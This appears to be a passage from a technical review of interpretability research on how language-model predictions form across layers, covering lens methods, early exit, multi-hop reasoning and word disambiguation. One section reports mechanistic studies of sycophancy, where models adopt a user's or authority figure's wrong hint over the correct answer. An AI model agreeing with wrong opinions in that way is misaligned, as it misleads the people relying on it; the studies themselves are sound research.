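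A reading that predicts the output well may also be a poor guide to where the model can be influenced. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to choose the layer at which to add a steering vector in Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, in four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so in only one. For analogies, the tuned lens picked a layer three steps too early, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at the best layer.

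### Options, facts and parts of speech

Later guesses are more like drafts. Gupta and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and three classification tasks, with four worked examples in each prompt. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking. The order among them settled only in the second half. In Pythia-6.9B, the top option kept changing on the exam questions, and on film reviews the model favoured "positive", on average, until the last layer.

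An activation patching test, which doesn't use a lens, supports the division into two phases. The researchers ran Pythia-6.9B on a film review, copied the vector at the position where the answer would come, and inserted it at the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but when they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

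In three of the four models, this change happened at the same layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens put the change too late, partly because "neutral" ranked among the top answers to film reviews although it wasn't an option.

So by the later layers, the vector at the answer position has fixed which set of options the model will choose from. The early result is less informative about drafts, because later layers can still attend to the exam question and rebuild whatever the swap destroyed. That suggests they don't depend on an early guess at that position, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are editing one. The test also checked only whether the answer came from the right set, not whether it was correct.

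For facts, Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the eventual answer reached the top rank in the lens's output. One-token answers did so at around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B. In longer answers, the first token did not reach the top rank until about layer 25 in both models. In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers such as "New York City" reached it at around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

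The numbers fall because once "New" is part of the text, the model processes it from the first layer up, and "York" is then a likely next word even without any information about the Statue of Liberty. It is less clear why the first token of a long answer should take more layers than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. But the difference disappeared for wrong answers, so it may have more to do with which facts the models have learned well.

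The depth at which an answer first appears may also depend on where the relevant text is. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) had GPT-2 find an answer among several documents. The gap between the first correct prediction and the settled one was longest when the relevant document was in the middle.

In ordinary text, words such as "the" and "a" became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final one for function words and punctuation as for content words. The frequency objection applies fully here, because if the lens outputs "the" by default, every text where the model's final prediction is "the" counts as an early success. The result for facts is less vulnerable to this objection,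 because no lens outputs "Bogotá" by default.

### Drafts that can be read in full

The most literal drafts come from encoder-decoder models, which have two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the input, and the decoder writes the output while attending to the encoder's final vectors. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) instead gave the decoder vectors from a middle layer of the encoder and had it generate text from those.

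They tried this with a translation model and an English sentence about a man named Siminoff, who appeared on a shopping channel in late 2017. Given the first encoder layer's output, the decoder wrote a fluent French sentence about television that had nothing to do with him. With layer 4, the translation was about someone selling the television channel. With layer 5, it was about Siminoff appearing on the channel in 2017. The translation from layer 7 added that it was a shopping channel, and the one from layer 11 added "late".

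Whisper, a speech recognition model, showed a similar progression on a recording of "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". The first seven layers gave no text and the next seven gave unrelated phrases. Layer 15 produced almost the whole sentence, with "not news" in place of "not in use", and layer 21 corrected the mistake.

The outputs from layer 5 onward in the translation model and layer 15 onward in Whisper are what we would expect if early predictions were rough drafts. Outputs from earlier layers look like guesses the decoder makes from vectors it can't use. In a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained on logic problems, the decoder wrote well-formed answers even when its input was random noise, so the fluency of an early draft is weak evidence about the encoder. Whisper's transcript also went from nonsense to nearly complete between one layer and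 the next, rather than improving gradually.

The third layer of the logic model could already solve formulas in which each variable's value can be read off separately. When two variables had to differ, it often gave each the value that its own part of the formula suggested, regardless of the connection between them. These mistaken predictions can usefully be called drafts because they are based on part of the relevant information, and the next layers fix them by combining the parts.

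### Stopping early

Early exit is a practical test of the rough-draft view, because it pays off only if a middle layer's guess is already good enough. The usual rule relies on confidence. After each layer, the system computes next-token probabilities and stops at the first layer where the highest one reaches a threshold τ:

exit layer = lowest l such that max p(token | h(l)) ≥ τ

Suppose a 32-layer model writes 100 tokens, and 30 of them pass the threshold at layer 20. Each of the 30 skips 12 layers, so the model saves 360 of 3,200 layer computations, or about 11%. The real saving is smaller, because checking the probabilities takes time. A token that stops at layer 20 also leaves no vectors in the layers above for later tokens to attend to, so the system has to fill them in.

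Early systems of this kind added a small trained classifier to each layer of BERT-like models, or an extra unembedding to each layer of models that generate text. Researchers reported that this usefully reduced computation in models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Because the added classifiers and unembeddings were trained, their success doesn't show that an ordinary model's middle layers hold usable predictions.

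In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models without trained exits, reading every layer with the logit lens. For each token, they ran the full model and then used an oracle, a rule with access to the final result, to pick the earliest layer whose scores were similar enough to the final ones. A practical system could not use this rule, because running the full model first saves no computation. For each model, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. They used 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

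| Model | MMLU accuracy, full and early (%) | MMLU layers skipped (%) | GSM8K accuracy, full and early (%) | GSM8K layers skipped (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 41, 38 | 4.69 | 21, 17 | 2.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 54, 52 | 0.18 | 37, 33 | 0.04 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76, 73 | 0.32 | 85, 82 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24, 24 | 0.00 | 53, 53 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41, 39 | 0.10 | 54, 51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74, 69 | 7.26 | 61, 57 | 4.48 |

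Even the largest of these savings, 4.69%, is only one and a half of Llama2-7B's 32 layers per token. On the maths problems, skipping even less reduced the number of correct answers by a fifth.

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit because better training makes fuller use of every layer. The drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3 fits that account, but two other results do not. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B in 2025, and it skipped more layers than any of the other models. It did so despite being a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feedforward weights for each token, a design that Wei and colleagues argue is generally less suited to early exit. Their overall score for early-exit suitability also rises over three generations of Qwen, from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51. The differences between model families look at least as large as any trend over time.

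The test isn't a true upper limit either. The oracle compares the scores of the whole vocabulary, so it can reject a layer that already ranks the right token first. Like the logit lens, it also misses content in a different format. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that trained exits do better. A version of Llama3-8B trained for early exit with the LayerSkip method scored 0.54 on their scale, compared with 0.46 for the original. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) nevertheless reports speed-ups for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, with accuracy losses of 2% to 4%, on tasks such as classifying Amazon reviews.

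These results do rule out the possibility that current models routinely finish a prediction in the middle layers and pass it up unchanged in the form the unembedding expects. In Pythia-12B, this form of agreement with the final layer even declined during training, and a long stretch of low similarity appeared in the middle layers.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Sometimes the later layers make the answer worse, which researchers call overthinking. (The word has another meaning for models that reason in writing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses it for a model that writes down the correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one.)

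Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, provoked overthinking with mislabelled examples. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to label. In one version all the labels were right, and in the other they were consistently shifted, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport" and every sport "animal". The researchers applied the logit lens to each layer and counted how often the layer's prediction favoured the true label, after correcting for the models' general preference for some labels over others.

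Accuracy was similar with true and false examples in the early layers. Beyond a certain depth, it kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The shortened models stop after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

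| Model | False examples, full model (%) | False examples, shortened (%) | True examples, full model (%) | True examples, shortened (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The effect is large in GPT-J, modest in GPT2-XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX. It also depends on the prompt's wording. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell for 10 of 15 prompt formats.

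Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect in GPT-J to attention. Disabling only the attention heads above layer 16 brought accuracy to 47.6%, nearly as high as when they removed those layers entirely, while disabling only the feedforward parts barely helped. They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Disabling the five strongest closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, and lowered accuracy with true examples by about one point. Disabling five random heads did almost nothing. They had chosen the heads on a toy task, so the result on the other datasets is good evidence that these heads copy false labels in general. When only half the labels were false, however, disabling the same five heads closed just 15% of the gap.

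Whether the final answer is a mistake depends on how we interpret the prompt. We can reasonably read forty examples with vegetables labeled "sport" as an instruction to do the same. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) propose that models first solve the task and then translate the result into the labels in the examples. If so, the middle layers hold the answer before translation, and the later layers follow the instruction.

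Halawi and colleagues argue against simple relabelling using a variant that replaces "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With these labels, stopping early no longer beat chance, so the meaning of the labels matters. But translation would also produce this result, because a middle layer that represents "positive" should not favour "A" until the model has applied the mapping.

A single false example is harder to interpret as an instruction. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that just one example with a corrupted rule substantially lowered performance on tasks where the model must infer the rule.

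Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, is a cleaner test because an opinion doesn't redefine the labels. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) looked for its origin in the late layers, using the logit lens and patching vectors between runs with and without the opinion. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributed wrong hints to people with different levels of authority. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, the hinted answer permanently overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, answers hinted at by people with less authority never permanently overtook the correct one.

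The pattern doesn't hold in every model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that the signal for the correct answer peaked 73% of the way through Gemma-2-2B's layers and then weakened. The signal peaked at 94% in Mistral-7B and kept rising through the last layer in Llama-3.1-70B.

A late change in the logit lens's reading can also have an early cause. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the model it studied began to retrieve answers at layer 17, but that patching in vectors from a run without the misleading opinion began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore affected the vectors before there was any answer to override. The logit lens can't show this effect until the answers become readable, so it makes the opinion's influence look later than it is.

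Later layers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one when the prompt isn't misleading. Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries. With normal capitalisation, all three gave more correct answers from a middle encoder layer than from the last one, but with lowercase questions the last layer was best. Such reversals were rare in their logic model, where the fifth of six layers was right and the sixth wrong in 2.6% of cases.

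For ordinary text, *Darkness Visible* found that the correct next token ranked first at some depth for 46.9% of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39.0%. So for about 8% of tokens, the correct prediction appeared at an earlier layer but was lost by the last one. Some of these early predictions were right by chance, since a lens that gives "the" by default in the early layers is right whenever the next word is "the", regardless of what the model has computed by then.

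## Do the steps of a problem appear in order through the layers?

Some questions take more than one lookup. To complete "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to get from champagne to France and from France to Paris. A middle layer could then hold a result that later layers need to produce the answer, such as France, rather than an early version of the answer itself. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and they call the process latent multi-hop reasoning when the model writes nothing between the question and the answer.

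If the model takes the two hops in order, France should become readable at a lower layer than Paris. Replacing France with Japan between those layers should change the answer to Tokyo, but the same replacement at higher layers, after the model has looked up the capital, should not change the answer.

Even if "France" is readable at an earlier layer than "Paris", the answer may not depend on it. If "champagne" often appeared near "Paris" in the training text, the model could go straight to the answer, and "France" could be readable only because it is associated with both. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises a subtler possibility for the same question. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly a general "Frenchness" direction plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then get the first from "champagne" and the second from the rest of the question in parallel and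 add them, which would make "France" readable even though it was never an intermediate step.

The order matters because a model can run out of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its written reasoning, and notes that information travels at most L steps in one pass through L layers. Without written steps, a model that takes the hops in order has to make the second hop in a later layer than the first, and the weights of the later layers may not contain the fact it needs.

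### The middle entity and the answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To limit shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly without the starting entity (here, "Imagine") or its relation to the middle entity ("the performer of").

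They then used Patchscopes, which has a model put a copied vector into words. They applied it to the last token of "Imagine", where the model first has enough text to identify Lennon, and to the final "is", where it has to produce the answer. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly (172 to 656 per model).

| Model | Layers | Middle entity, at "Imagine" | Middle entity, at "is" | Answer, at "is" |
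| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, Lennon became readable at "Imagine" on average about 4 to 9 layers before Ono became readable at "is". The order is less clear at the final token alone, where the answer became readable slightly before the middle entity in three of the models. So the evidence for a sequence comes from comparing two tokens rather than from watching one vector change from Lennon to Ono. The averages also cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes recovered the middle entity at "Imagine" in only 46% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%.

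Information passes from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for Lennon in the final token's representation. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

A second set contained questions that the model got wrong even though it answered both hops correctly when asked them separately. If these failures happen because the model identifies Lennon too late, Lennon should become readable at a higher layer than in the successful cases. This happened in four of the six models, by as much as three layers in Llama 3 8B, but Lennon became readable slightly earlier in the other two. The timing alone therefore gives modest support for this explanation.

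### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a form of activation patching that they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and copy one token's vector after some layer.
2. Run the same question again.
3. At a lower layer, replace the same token's vector with the copy, and let the model continue from there.

For example, copying a vector from layer 15 back to layer 5 sends it through layers 6 to 15 a second time. The vector may already encode Lennon, so if those layers contain the fact about his wife, they can now use it. The method adds no weights and needs no training. Researchers have also applied it to ambiguous words.

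Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. In the Llama models, it worked better on the final token than on "Imagine" (47% versus 39% in Llama 3 8B).

These rates are much weaker evidence than they seem, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 combinations. The same rule helps explain why back-patching appeared to leave every correctly answered question intact, because one harmless combination was enough. With so many attempts, some repairs may be luck. A useful control would run the same search for a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as another musician's wife, and count how often the search found it.

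The successful combinations follow a pattern, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching the final token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which is where the extra processing should help if Biran and colleagues are right. They don't propose back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

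### Shortcuts and longer chains

Biran and colleagues' filter catches a shortcut only if the model still answers correctly with part of the question missing. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use a stricter filter. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" simply because her name often appears near it. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting entity and answer may have appeared together in training.

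*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trains models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so no text could have linked the start of a chain to its end. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented one with a real one. Models can therefore do latent two-hop reasoning, but knowing both facts doesn't guarantee it. One possible reason for the failure is that further training stores a new fact in only some layers, and the second hop may need it in others.

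*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found the expected order with two hops. It tracked probabilities at the two tokens that name the relations, such as "performer" and "spouse". The middle entity had a high probability at the first token by layer 5, and the probability of the answer rose at the second token above layer 5.

Longer chains are harder to fit into this scheme. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. When Llama 3 8B got every hop right separately, it correctly answered 59% of the full questions with two hops and 41% of those with three or four. The figures for GPT-J were 44% for two hops, 27% for three and 19% for four.

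Using Patchscopes on the correctly answered questions, Liu and colleagues found that the answer could become readable before the middle entities. They call this layer-order inversion. These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B:

| Hops | Questions | First middle entity, at the starting entity | Answer, at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
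| 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The steps appear in the usual order on two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions the answer appears first, even though three lookups should come before it. The reversal is less clear in GPT-J, where the first middle entity of four-hop questions appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, and that average comes from only 42 questions.

Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many loosely associated facts at once and that attention in the upper layers picks out the relevant one. An answer that appears early would then be a bit like a hunch. To test whether such early answers affect the output, they replaced single vectors with vectors from a run in which they had added noise to the starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing lower-layer vectors at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the starting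 entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last few tokens mattered much less than the starting entity.

That is a problem for the proposal, because Llama 3 8B shows the clearest inversion. The answer that Patchscopes found at layer 4 may contribute little to the model's output. Patchscopes can also supply part of an answer itself. The four-hop reversal in Llama 3 8B remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious descriptions, but they didn't remove questions that a model could guess from the starting entity, as Biran and colleagues tried to do. Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that models don't always process each hop in its own band of layers, but weaker evidence about what they do instead.

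### Unspoken steps in Claude

The most detailed evidence for ordered steps comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude models. The lens lists words that a vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers and reported each layer's depth as a percentage.

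In Sonnet 4.5, the readable content lies between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier layers are noisy, and the last few mostly reflect the next token. In between, the same words tend to rank highly from one token to the next, as one would expect of a topic or a goal.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completes correctly with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. At the final token, all three numbers were absent from the readout for roughly the first third of the layers and then rose together. They separated at around 71% depth, where 21 became the top-ranked token in the readout. The number 42 reached the top about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Activation patching gave the same order, so the order isn't just a by-product of the lens.

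With 25 sampled layers, eight points is only about two samples, so the shift from 21 to 42 may be more gradual than it looks. The early rise of all three numbers also suggests that the steps overlap somewhat. Still, the numbers appear in the order the calculation requires, at a single token and without any written working. The reviewer found this particularly compelling.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses such intermediate results by swapping one concept for another along the lens's directions. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the unspoken middle concept is "spider". Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, with a replacement picked at random from the same category, the matching new answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

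The "spider" direction might contain a bit of "8", so that exchanging it alters the answer without changing any intermediate step. If so, exchanging "spider" should work at the same depth as exchanging "8" directly. In Sonnet 4.5, however, exchanging the middle concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier. The reviewer argues that this also counts against the "Frenchness" explanation, under which France and Paris would share the same general direction and exchanging either should work about equally well. The reviewer's own team did not find that exchanging the middle concept worked earlier in Qwen 3.6 27B, so the argument may not apply to every model.

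In another test, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each middle concept without using the lens, by averaging vectors from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each direction into a small part that a few of the lens's directions could express, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping only the small part changed the answer to match the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and 6% when they held the small part fixed. The later layers therefore seem to get the middle concept mostly from a small part of the vector.

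A model can also use the same intermediate result for different second steps. If "France" is an intermediate result, replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried such replacements with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. Countries worked best. Number words worked poorly, which is surprising given the arithmetic example. The researchers suggest that the model may process small numbers outside the readable part of the vector, or that its working representation of a number doesn't line up with the direction for the number's token.

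Some tasks hardly use the part of the model's activations that the lens can read. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero, but its scores for judging the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a passage barely changed. On school maths problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that written steps replace results the model would otherwise have to carry from layer to layer.

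Gurnee and colleagues compare this readable content to the global workspace because the model can report it, many later components can use it and only a few ideas fit at once. In this neuroscience theory, specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the finding a landmark but list several differences between models and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace with recurrent loops, which a forward pass lacks, and probably relies on dedicated cells. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although a later analysis suggests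 the number of unrelated ideas is about six. They also wanted evidence that content enters all at once, as it seems to in people, and the experiment with blended country names provides some. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared space, but gives no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If each step needs its own layers, models should use their upper layers more on longer problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and didn't find it.

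In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The direction of the contributions changes at about the same depth. Much of the first half tends to partly erase what is already in the stream, while the second half mostly strengthens it. The logit lens's prediction also starts to approach the final one at this point.

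One version of their layer-skipping test measured, across all tokens, how much skipping each layer changed what the later layers added. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it still affected the current prediction. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction without building much on one another.

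To compare problems, Csordás and colleagues condensed the effects on later tokens into a single score. If e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l, then

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Suppose a four-layer model has effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on an easy question. The score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If a harder question reversed the effects, the score would be 3. In the real models, the score did not rise with either the difficulty of competition maths problems or the number of hops in MQuAKE. The tests used 20 examples for each level, so they could have missed a small trend, but not a steady increase of several layers per hop.

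They also replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector, to see up to which layer that token still matters. In an arithmetic example, every number in the expression mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and none mattered much above it. If the model worked step by step, the numbers for the later steps should matter up to higher layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but again used the same number of layers for each step.

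A larger model may spread similar processing over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The added layers still help, since among 132 open models, deeper ones performed better even after accounting for width.

### Comparing the findings

The two-hop results are more consistent than they seem. In the models Biran and colleagues tested, the answer became readable between about 38% and 51% of the way through the layers. Both hops can therefore fit into roughly the first half, where Csordás and colleagues also find that layers build on each other. In Llama 2 7B, the answer was readable at around layer 16, but its first token did not rank highest in the layers' own outputs until around layer 25. A model could find the answer near the middle and use the upper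 half to prepare to output it.

The results for longer chains also agree. Liu et al. and Csordás et al. used different methods on MQuAKE, and neither found that extra hops shift computation to higher layers.

The results conflict on arithmetic. In Opus 4.5, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the readout one after another in the last 30% of the layers, whereas Llama 3.1 seems to do no step-by-step work there. Part of the difference may come from what the tests can detect. The Claude readings all come from the final token. If a model first gathers every number at that token and then calculates there, replacing the earlier tokens' vectors in the upper layers will have no effect, however many steps remain. The depth score also misses steps that a model completes at the token where it produces the answer, because it counts only effects on later tokens.

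The layer-skipping test is harder to dismiss because it included effects at the same token. Csordás and colleagues also took the largest effect over all tokens and problems, so an occasional deep calculation would still show up. But they measured the total size of the change in a layer's contribution, and in Claude the part of the vector that carries an intermediate result is small. A change from 21 to 22 could greatly affect the answer but barely change this measure. Most of the skipping results also come from ten school maths problems. If the text included their worked solutions, the model had little need to calculate several steps at a single token.

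Models may also differ. Even among open models, Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow the usual pattern. Its lower layers hardly build on information from earlier tokens, and a single layer, around layer 40, then brings in most of that information at once. The kind of task may matter as well. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic differences in internal processing between tasks that mainly require recalling facts and tasks that require reasoning, but makes no causal claims. A finding about chains of facts may therefore not apply to sums.

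Training seems to matter more than the basic design. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the later steps of a calculation did use more layers. The effect was stronger in an architecture that reuses the same layers several times, so that a fact or skill learned for the first step can also serve the second. Training Llama 3.2 3B further on the same kind of problems barely changed how it used its depth. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to put the steps in order, but a model that has already learned to work another way may not switch easily.

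## What happens when a model uses a word before it has worked it out?

A calculation that stays at one token can use every layer in turn. Timing starts to matter when a later token needs the result. Leaving out the rescaling, an attention head in layer l+1 adds this to the vector of token t:

head output(t) = Σ a(t, s) · M · h(l, s), summed over every token s up to t

Here h(l, s) is the vector of token s after layer l, a(t, s) is the attention weight, and M is a fixed matrix. Every vector in the sum comes from the same layer, even if the model has already finished processing the earlier tokens.

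If the vector for "bank" doesn't represent the river sense until layer 25 of a 42-layer model, only layers 26 to 42 can use that result at later tokens. For it to help, those layers must still attend to "bank" and still be able to change the answer. A later token can also get the context directly by attending to "fishing rod", so resolving "bank" late can cause an error but doesn't always.

### A race between two processes

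Lepori and colleagues argue that models make this kind of error. They call it a race condition, a programming term for a fault in which parallel processes finish in the wrong order. One process adds information about the fishing rod to the vector for "bank", while the other carries information from that vector to the tokens of a question about the bank. If the second process happens before the first has finished, the model may answer about the wrong kind of bank.

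Under this hypothesis, information from the word's vector reaches the question tokens during a critical window of layers, and anything the vector gains later comes too late to affect the answer. Errors would then occur because the vector is still incomplete during that window.

The main tests used Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers, and three sets of yes/no questions:

| Set | Example of a clue | Pair of questions | Number of pairs |
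| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ambiguous nouns | The speaker is holding a fishing rod | Is the bank a geographical feature? A financial institution? | 120 |
| Countries and capitals | Egypt has just renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut | Is the capital named Beirut? Cairo? | 741 |
| 40 professions | The soldier is somebody's grandmother | Is the soldier a woman? A man? | 240 |

A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both questions right. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and always answering "yes" would get none.

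Given only the clue and the question, the model's accuracy was close to the maximum. Lepori and colleagues then inserted up to five unrelated Wikipedia sentences around the clue, and accuracy dropped sharply on all three question sets. In one arrangement of the capitals questions, a single inserted sentence lowered accuracy to 49%. For their internal tests, they looked for arrangements with accuracy near 50%, so that an intervention could either raise or lower it. The closest they found for the professions set was 85%, so an intervention could raise accuracy there by at most 15 percentage points.

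### When the window closes

To locate the window, Lepori and colleagues added up the attention from all later tokens to the word at each layer. The total peaked in the middle layers on all three sets. This is only a rough guide, because later tokens apparently keep attending to a word after the window has closed. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, attention to the word was raised from about layer 7 to layer 18, although their other tests suggest that the window closes near layer 10.

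They also applied the logit lens to the last token of the question and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". In the lower layers, the average difference between the two scores was the same whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The averages separated in the middle layers, and by around layer 20 they clearly indicated the eventual answer. But individual answers couldn't be read until the last several layers, because the lens was biased towards "no" in the first half of the layers and "yes" in the second, regardless of the right answer.

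The best evidence for the window comes from blocking attention five layers at a time. Blocking attention to the inserted sentences raised accuracy, and blocking attention to the clue lowered it, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely affects later tokens. However, the block stopped every other token, including those of the question, from attending to the clue, so the experiment shows in which layers the clue matters but not whether its information travels through "bank".

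### Late or never

The second claim requires the word's own vector to be unfinished. Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes to have the model describe the vector at every second layer, and another language model judged which sense each description fitted. For "spring" in the sense of a water source, the description was of a Java programming framework at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and water flowing out of the ground at layer 8. For "bow" in the sense of a bow on a ribbon, the description was still of a weapon at layer 6 and changed to a decorative knot at layer 8. In both cases, the right sense appeared about a dozen layers before the window closed.

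With inserted sentences, correct descriptions tended to appear at higher layers, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the model answered incorrectly, fewer words received a correct description at any layer. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes never resolves the word. A race doesn't cause these errors, because the answer would be wrong however long the window lasted.

The inserted sentences could also interfere with the model's interpretation of "bank" without delaying it. They take up part of the attention, so the vector for "bank" may contain less information from the clue at every layer. An intervention is needed to distinguish this weaker signal from a late one.

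### What the patching shows

In cross-patching, Lepori and colleagues copied the word's vector from a run without inserted sentences into the same layer of a run that had them. Accuracy rose on all three sets, which suggests that a poor vector for the word causes some of the errors. The result is weak evidence about timing, because the copied vector may be better at every layer.

Back-patching, also used in the tests on two-step questions, tests timing more directly because it copies a vector from a higher layer into a lower one within the same prompt. It raised accuracy on all three sets, by more than 30 points for the ambiguous words. The model had apparently worked out a useful vector for the word, but in too high a layer.

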